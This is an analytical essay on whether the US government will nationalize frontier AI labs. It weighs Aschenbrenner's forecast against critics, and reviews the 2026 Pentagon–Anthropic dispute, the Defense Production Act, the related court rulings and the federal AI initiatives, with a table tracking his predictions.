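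The project would use too much electricity to hide, so China would know about it from the start and could slow it by delaying shipments of data-center parts. Harris and Harris also argue that Congress would probably pay for the whole project only after AI had shown abilities obviously like those of a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it would be too late to build the project securely.

Outsiders can't easily check the espionage findings. Many of the sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris redacted parts of the report. They cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but those cases don't establish that spies are inside every lab. Harris and Harris also say the government should secure the labs whether or not it launches a national project. So even someone who accepts all their findings could favor securing the labs without taking them over.

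Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or wise. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make one less dangerous, and proposes seven features:

- rules for getting news of dangerous capabilities to the leadership quickly
- procedures for pausing development
- a board to which Congress gives binding power over decisions such as training new models
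- internal auditors and a separate team to monitor risk
- a division that tracks rivals and prepares for diplomacy
- research on how to verify international agreements
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows part of the first from CRITIC, an alert system the government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants the leadership to stay willing to abandon the race if it can't solve alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend.

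A footnote in Hastings-Woodhouse's paper is more relevant to the forecast. It discusses the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. Read literally, the law could let a president force government contracts on companies and control the distribution of computing power, leaving private labs without enough chips to train frontier models. Ownership would not change, but the result could be close to nationalization. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. After *Youngstown*, much would depend on whether judges thought the Act authorized such broad control.

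### Why not just buy the technology?

Even if AI becomes as powerful as Aschenbrenner predicts, the government might not take it over. Every factory that makes tanks or missiles needs electricity, but private companies built most of the American grid. The government also buys steel, computers and jet engines from private firms. It protects the secrets of a stealth bomber by guarding the blueprints and the last few steps of production, while much of the supply chain stays open. It could likewise buy general-purpose AI models and keep secret the data and tools that turn them into military systems.

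This works well if a buyer has to add a lot to a model before it is useful in war. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that if the model can do most of the job by itself, anyone who steals the weights has most of the weapon. Nobody can copy a power grid this way. His reply has grown stronger since 2024. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organizations. Still, the risk of theft is mainly a reason for the government to control information and perhaps the release of models. It doesn't show that the government has to merge or own the labs.

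### Control by small steps

Other critics expect the government to gain a great deal of control without a Manhattan Project. Proponents of soft nationalization point out that private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into AI, and that companies such as Google and Meta have built their long-term plans around their AI labs. They argue that seizing the labs would cause years of legal and political conflict and give officials much that they don't want, since officials care far more about cyberattacks, weapons and China than about ordinary commercial products. They list thirteen sets of policy levers, from ordinary oversight to buying shares, and expect officials to use more of them as their worries grow. In their most extreme scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and the government takes over that one company and restricts similar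 research elsewhere.

The Cairo Review describes a ladder with three stages. In the first, visibility, companies have to report on their models, computing clusters and security incidents. Conditional permission follows, with the government restricting some releases and deciding who may use the riskiest capabilities. The last stage is operational integration, which includes classified development, secure facilities and government priority for chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government or a crisis intervenes. Four things could push Washington toward the third stage or beyond it:

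- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer says that general release is unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a deployment.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access, with the power to override the company.
- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American advantage.

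Aschenbrenner could reply that the obstacles to nationalization matter for an ordinary technology, but that officials who feared for the country's survival would probably find a way around share prices and lawsuits. The precedent of the railroads supports his argument, since their size didn't stop Wilson from taking them over in 1917. A lab that did classified work in a secure facility, with the government deciding who got its computing power, would also be hard to distinguish from part of The Project.

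The two forecasts therefore differ mostly over speed and whether the labs merge. The gradual forecast is more likely to be right about the next few years, because each step needs less money, fewer legal changes and less agreement than a takeover would. It is less informative about where the process ends. Officials may get what they want from a few early steps, or a crisis may lead them to take several at once.

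### Does the forecast encourage an arms race?

Some critics care less about whether Aschenbrenner's forecast is right than about its effects. They see it as an attempt to securitize AI, meaning to frame it as a national security issue. "Situational Awareness" mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

These critics draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose 2023 dissertation compared efforts to treat nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and other dangers as threats to all of humanity. Sears found that such efforts tend to fail when great powers put their own national security first. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the plan failed partly because the Soviet Union wouldn't give up building a bomb while the Americans already had one. Countries did much better on the ozone hole. The critics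 worry that officials who think survival depends on superintelligence will refuse to pause AI development even when they are ahead, and will find it hard to trust China enough for a joint project or a moratorium.

This objection undermines Aschenbrenner's claim to be merely describing events, but it is a strange objection to his prediction, because if announcing The Project makes it more likely, he is more likely to be right. Harris and Harris say his manifesto brought the idea of a superintelligence Manhattan Project into the mainstream, and the commission made its recommendation soon afterward. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which a freelance journalist wrote on the day the commission released its report, accused the commission of seeking a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

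In Aschenbrenner's defense, the rivalry with China would exist without him. The commission's *2024 Executive Summary* described Chinese leaders expanding their own national security state, and companies forming militias of civilians with skills in fields such as robotics and AI. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. But China announced that plan within days of an American announcement of $100 billion for Project Stargate, a data-center venture. China could not have planned an investment of that size in a few days, but it could have timed the announcement in response. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the Chinese military, and warns that each government treats the other's modest steps as proof of militarization.

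The abilities of new models have probably alarmed officials more than any essay has. But Aschenbrenner presented superintelligence as a contest that America must win, and he dismissed a pause with almost no argument. The critics are right that such an influential forecast needed a better case against the alternatives.

### The trouble with nuclear comparisons

Much of the case for The Project relies on comparing AI with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this comparison has won out over dozens of others and is misleading in parts. She compares the heads of frontier labs with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and finds the analogy useful as a warning that one person can make a decision that affects millions. But a nuclear launch kills directly and within half an hour, while releasing a dangerous model causes harm later, through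 the people who misuse it.

The comparison also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that the nuclear arsenal proves American institutions can handle terrible weapons responsibly. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limiting it. If the government copied the nuclear system for superintelligence, the president would replace a company's CEO as the one person in charge. That would be an improvement, because presidents are constrained by elections and courts, but it would fall well short of the checks and balances Aschenbrenner says he wants.

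Another difference is that the federal government owned the Manhattan Project, while today it depends on companies that already have the technology. In a commentary on a 2025 presidential order to combine Energy Department resources with those of technology firms, the South China Morning Post said the American state had gone from owner to "mere tenant". The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, arguing that people use such analogies because they are secretly comforting. The superpowers managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War, so in his view anyone who compares AI to the bomb implicitly assumes that things will turn out all right.

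Analogies can still be useful when the technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from early development to international agreements and domestic safety rules, and concludes that such comparisons can inform policy. That is a good reason to borrow a particular tool, such as an inspection system, but it is weaker support for a forecast, which depends on whether the conditions that led to a state monopoly are present again. The fear of a rival and the need for secrecy are present with AI, but AI also has a large private industry, which atomic energy lacked in 1942.

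### Would state control be good?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support public ownership of AI on democratic rather than security grounds. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) note that frontier models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models nearly as good. Investors may therefore decide that the companies will never earn a growing return, even though many people value their products. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research arms into something like national labs and run their computing like a water or electric utility. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

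Schneier and Sanders propose almost the opposite of The Project. They want open models that serve the public, and they call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to build superintelligence quickly and in secret. A government that owned the labs could follow either plan, and security agencies would have a strong claim to control anything that looked dangerous. Schneier and Sanders would also put researchers on civil-service pay and let the unhappy ones leave. That might work for maintaining a public utility, but it would be risky for a lab that had to stay ahead of private or foreign rivals.

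Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both public ownership and milder forms of control. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he uses "soft nationalization" for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, a narrower meaning than most writers on AI policy give it. Thierer argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. If the government owned part of AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which applications to develop, and he expects that competition, innovation and free speech would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

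This is a stronger argument against Schneier and Sanders than against Aschenbrenner, who shares Thierer's faith in the private sector but makes an exception for a technology he considers a weapon. Taxes and general rules won't keep a foreign intelligence service out of a data center. But Thierer's concern about speech applies to security measures too. An agency with the power to delay a model's release on security grounds could use that power against a company whose chatbot embarrassed the president.

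## The observed record: what Washington did to AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The government's harshest action against an AI company in this period came from a dispute over how a model could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without the company's restrictions, and Anthropic refused. The government then tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work and from every business that supplied the military. On release, ownership and organization, Washington mostly relied on voluntary agreements and did much less than its language suggested.

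### The ultimatum of February 2026

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputes. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

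In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on weapons that kill without human control and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that Congress hadn't written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

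Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a security risk with needing Claude enough to compel the company to supply it.

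Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth chose the designation, but the threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more for the takeover forecast, because people usually cite that law when they imagine the government commandeering a lab. In 1950, the Act let the president requisition property, control wages and prices, restrict consumer credit and intervene in labor disputes. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, so a president can't use the Act to seize a company.

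Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains how the remaining powers might apply to AI:

- **Gathering information.** The Biden administration used this power to make AI companies report on training, safety tests and model weights. Trump later rescinded the order.
- **Priority orders.** The government can go to the front of the line for a product the company already sells. Agencies do this routinely, including for software.
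- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can distribute materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets. Washington used this to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during Covid, but has otherwise barely used it.

The legal answer depends on what the government demands. If it demanded the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that the weights are identical and only the terms of sale have changed, which the allocation power seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, so the government is demanding a product the company sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, though neither argument is certain to win.

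Forcing Anthropic to *retrain* Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly authorize the government to demand one. By default, federal rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts have recently been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. In a similar dispute, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the Act. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if decisions about a model's training count as expression, which is unsettled.

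The uncertainty helps officials who threaten to use the Act. Defying an order can bring criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days, and officials may get what they want before any judge rules. But Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and the extension in force in February ran only through September 2026. Depriving private labs of chips, an idea Hastings-Woodhouse raised, would depend on the same little-tested allocation power.

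### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. A 2010 law, known as section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation by "any person".

The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's behavior during a war, that the company had become hostile through the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

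On August 27 the California court set aside the section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and gone beyond the statute. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin also relied on the government's behavior. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Within weeks, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

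The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law requires no bad motive, and that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic's case, because the company shapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

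Both courts can be right about the statutes, since Congress worded the two laws differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the government had punished criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had excluded a company for refusing an essential contract term. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin's account is more convincing on that point.

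The Pentagon still has a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick its own vendors, so the dispute is over whether it may also label a vendor a security threat.

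Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the September ruling, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticizes the majority for favoring a dictionary over Congress's own words. Every frontier lab trains new versions of its models, so if the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon can use the same threat against all of them.

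The practical damage was smaller than Hegseth's announcement implied. After the early rulings in April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could still work with other agencies and defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

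On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

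Meanwhile, the Pentagon found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. In June Trump signed a national security memorandum, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Agencies must ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, and must bring in models from several vendors. These rules give the government more control over how AI is used across the industry, but buying from several competing firms is almost the opposite of merging them into one project.

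### Information and release

Washington has been much gentler about what companies must disclose and when they may release a model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, imposes nothing as strict as Biden's reporting rules. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

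A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Trump's order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Still, the order gives an intelligence agency a regular role in deciding which commercial models deserve special treatment. A later president or Congress could make that role compulsory without first having to build the testing system.

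The government went further with Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, directing a temporary restriction on it in connection with a reported flaw in its safeguards. This is the closest the record comes to government control over release. But the restriction was temporary and covered one model, and the June order gives the government no power to impose a permanent system in which officials approve every model.

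### Stakes without control

Trump and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have talked about the government holding stakes in AI companies. The nearest precedent is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the company, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

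None of the orders, contracts or designations of 2025 and 2026 gave the government shares in a frontier lab. The Intel deal suggests that a stake might change less than people expect. Washington owns a large part of Intel but has little say in running it, and it tried to dictate Anthropic's terms of service without owning any of the company. For anyone worried about state control of AI, military contracts probably deserve more attention than government shareholdings.

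### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on November 24, 2025, is a program to use AI for science, and it doesn't take over anyone's models. It resembles the start of a Manhattan Project in that it sits under the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the atomic program. The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes 15 agencies working with companies, universities and the national labs on scientific problems. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported in July that agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. The money committed is less than 2 percent of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

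On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term also covers ordinary AI, so a federal "super intelligence" program may not involve superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force five days later and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Michael from the Pentagon and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office among the members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump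 and his chief of staff.

The Force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI and talk to companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. The Associated Press account mentions no budget and no power to give companies orders. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. But as described, the Force resembles the advisory boards of 1947 more than the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants and the fuel. In the week before the announcement, AI executives visited the White House, and Trump said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

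### Congress and China

The strongest proposals for control over release come from Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that were pending on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

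None of these is law. If one passed, the government would gain a power over release that Trump's June order disclaims, but a civilian department would hold it. The national security state would have little role in that kind of government control, which would be closer to how Washington treats new drugs than to how it treated uranium.

Like the United States, China steers its AI labs mostly without owning them, but it does so more openly. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow political content rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. State investors have also taken "golden shares", small stakes that can come with a board seat, in units of internet companies such as ByteDance. Chinese officials therefore have more formal control over what reaches the public, while the American government's hardest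 fight has been over what its own military may do with a model. But Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which a government running a secret superintelligence project would be unlikely to allow.

### Aschenbrenner's predictions by December 2026

Nearly all of Aschenbrenner's predictions about the government are for later dates. A loose version of his forecast has nearly come true, since he expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and eight companies now have agreements for classified work. The bolder version has not come true, because Washington is spreading its business among competitors, and its worst dispute with a lab ended with the Pentagon expelling the lab. He also expected officials to turn somber. Some in Congress have, but the White House promises a "golden age" and says it intends to win the AI race.

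| Dates | Prediction | Status | Events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | Met | Models have solved research problems in mathematics that had defeated specialists for decades |
| 2026 or 2027 | The mood in Washington turns somber | Partly met | The NSA has a role in judging dangerous models and Congress has bills to block them, but the White House is upbeat |
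| 2026 or 2027 | Officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | Partly met | A congressional commission recommended one in 2024; the administration launched a program of AI for science |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | Labs, cloud companies and the government form a joint project | Not yet due | The Pentagon has separate agreements with eight companies and a policy of using several vendors |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | A few hundred core researchers move to a secure location | Not yet due | The June memorandum calls for high-security computing facilities, but to run AI systems |
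| Late 2026 to 2028 | Work begins on a trillion-dollar computing cluster | Not yet due | The Genesis Mission has commitments of just over $5 billion |
| 2027 or 2028 | Labs train models on clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI agents widely automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs | Not yet due | The window opens in January 2027 |
| 2028 or 2029 | AI rapidly improves AI in an "intelligence explosion" | Not yet due | The window opens in 2028 |
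| 2030 | Superintelligence exists | Not yet due | The federal government has adopted the word for AI in general |
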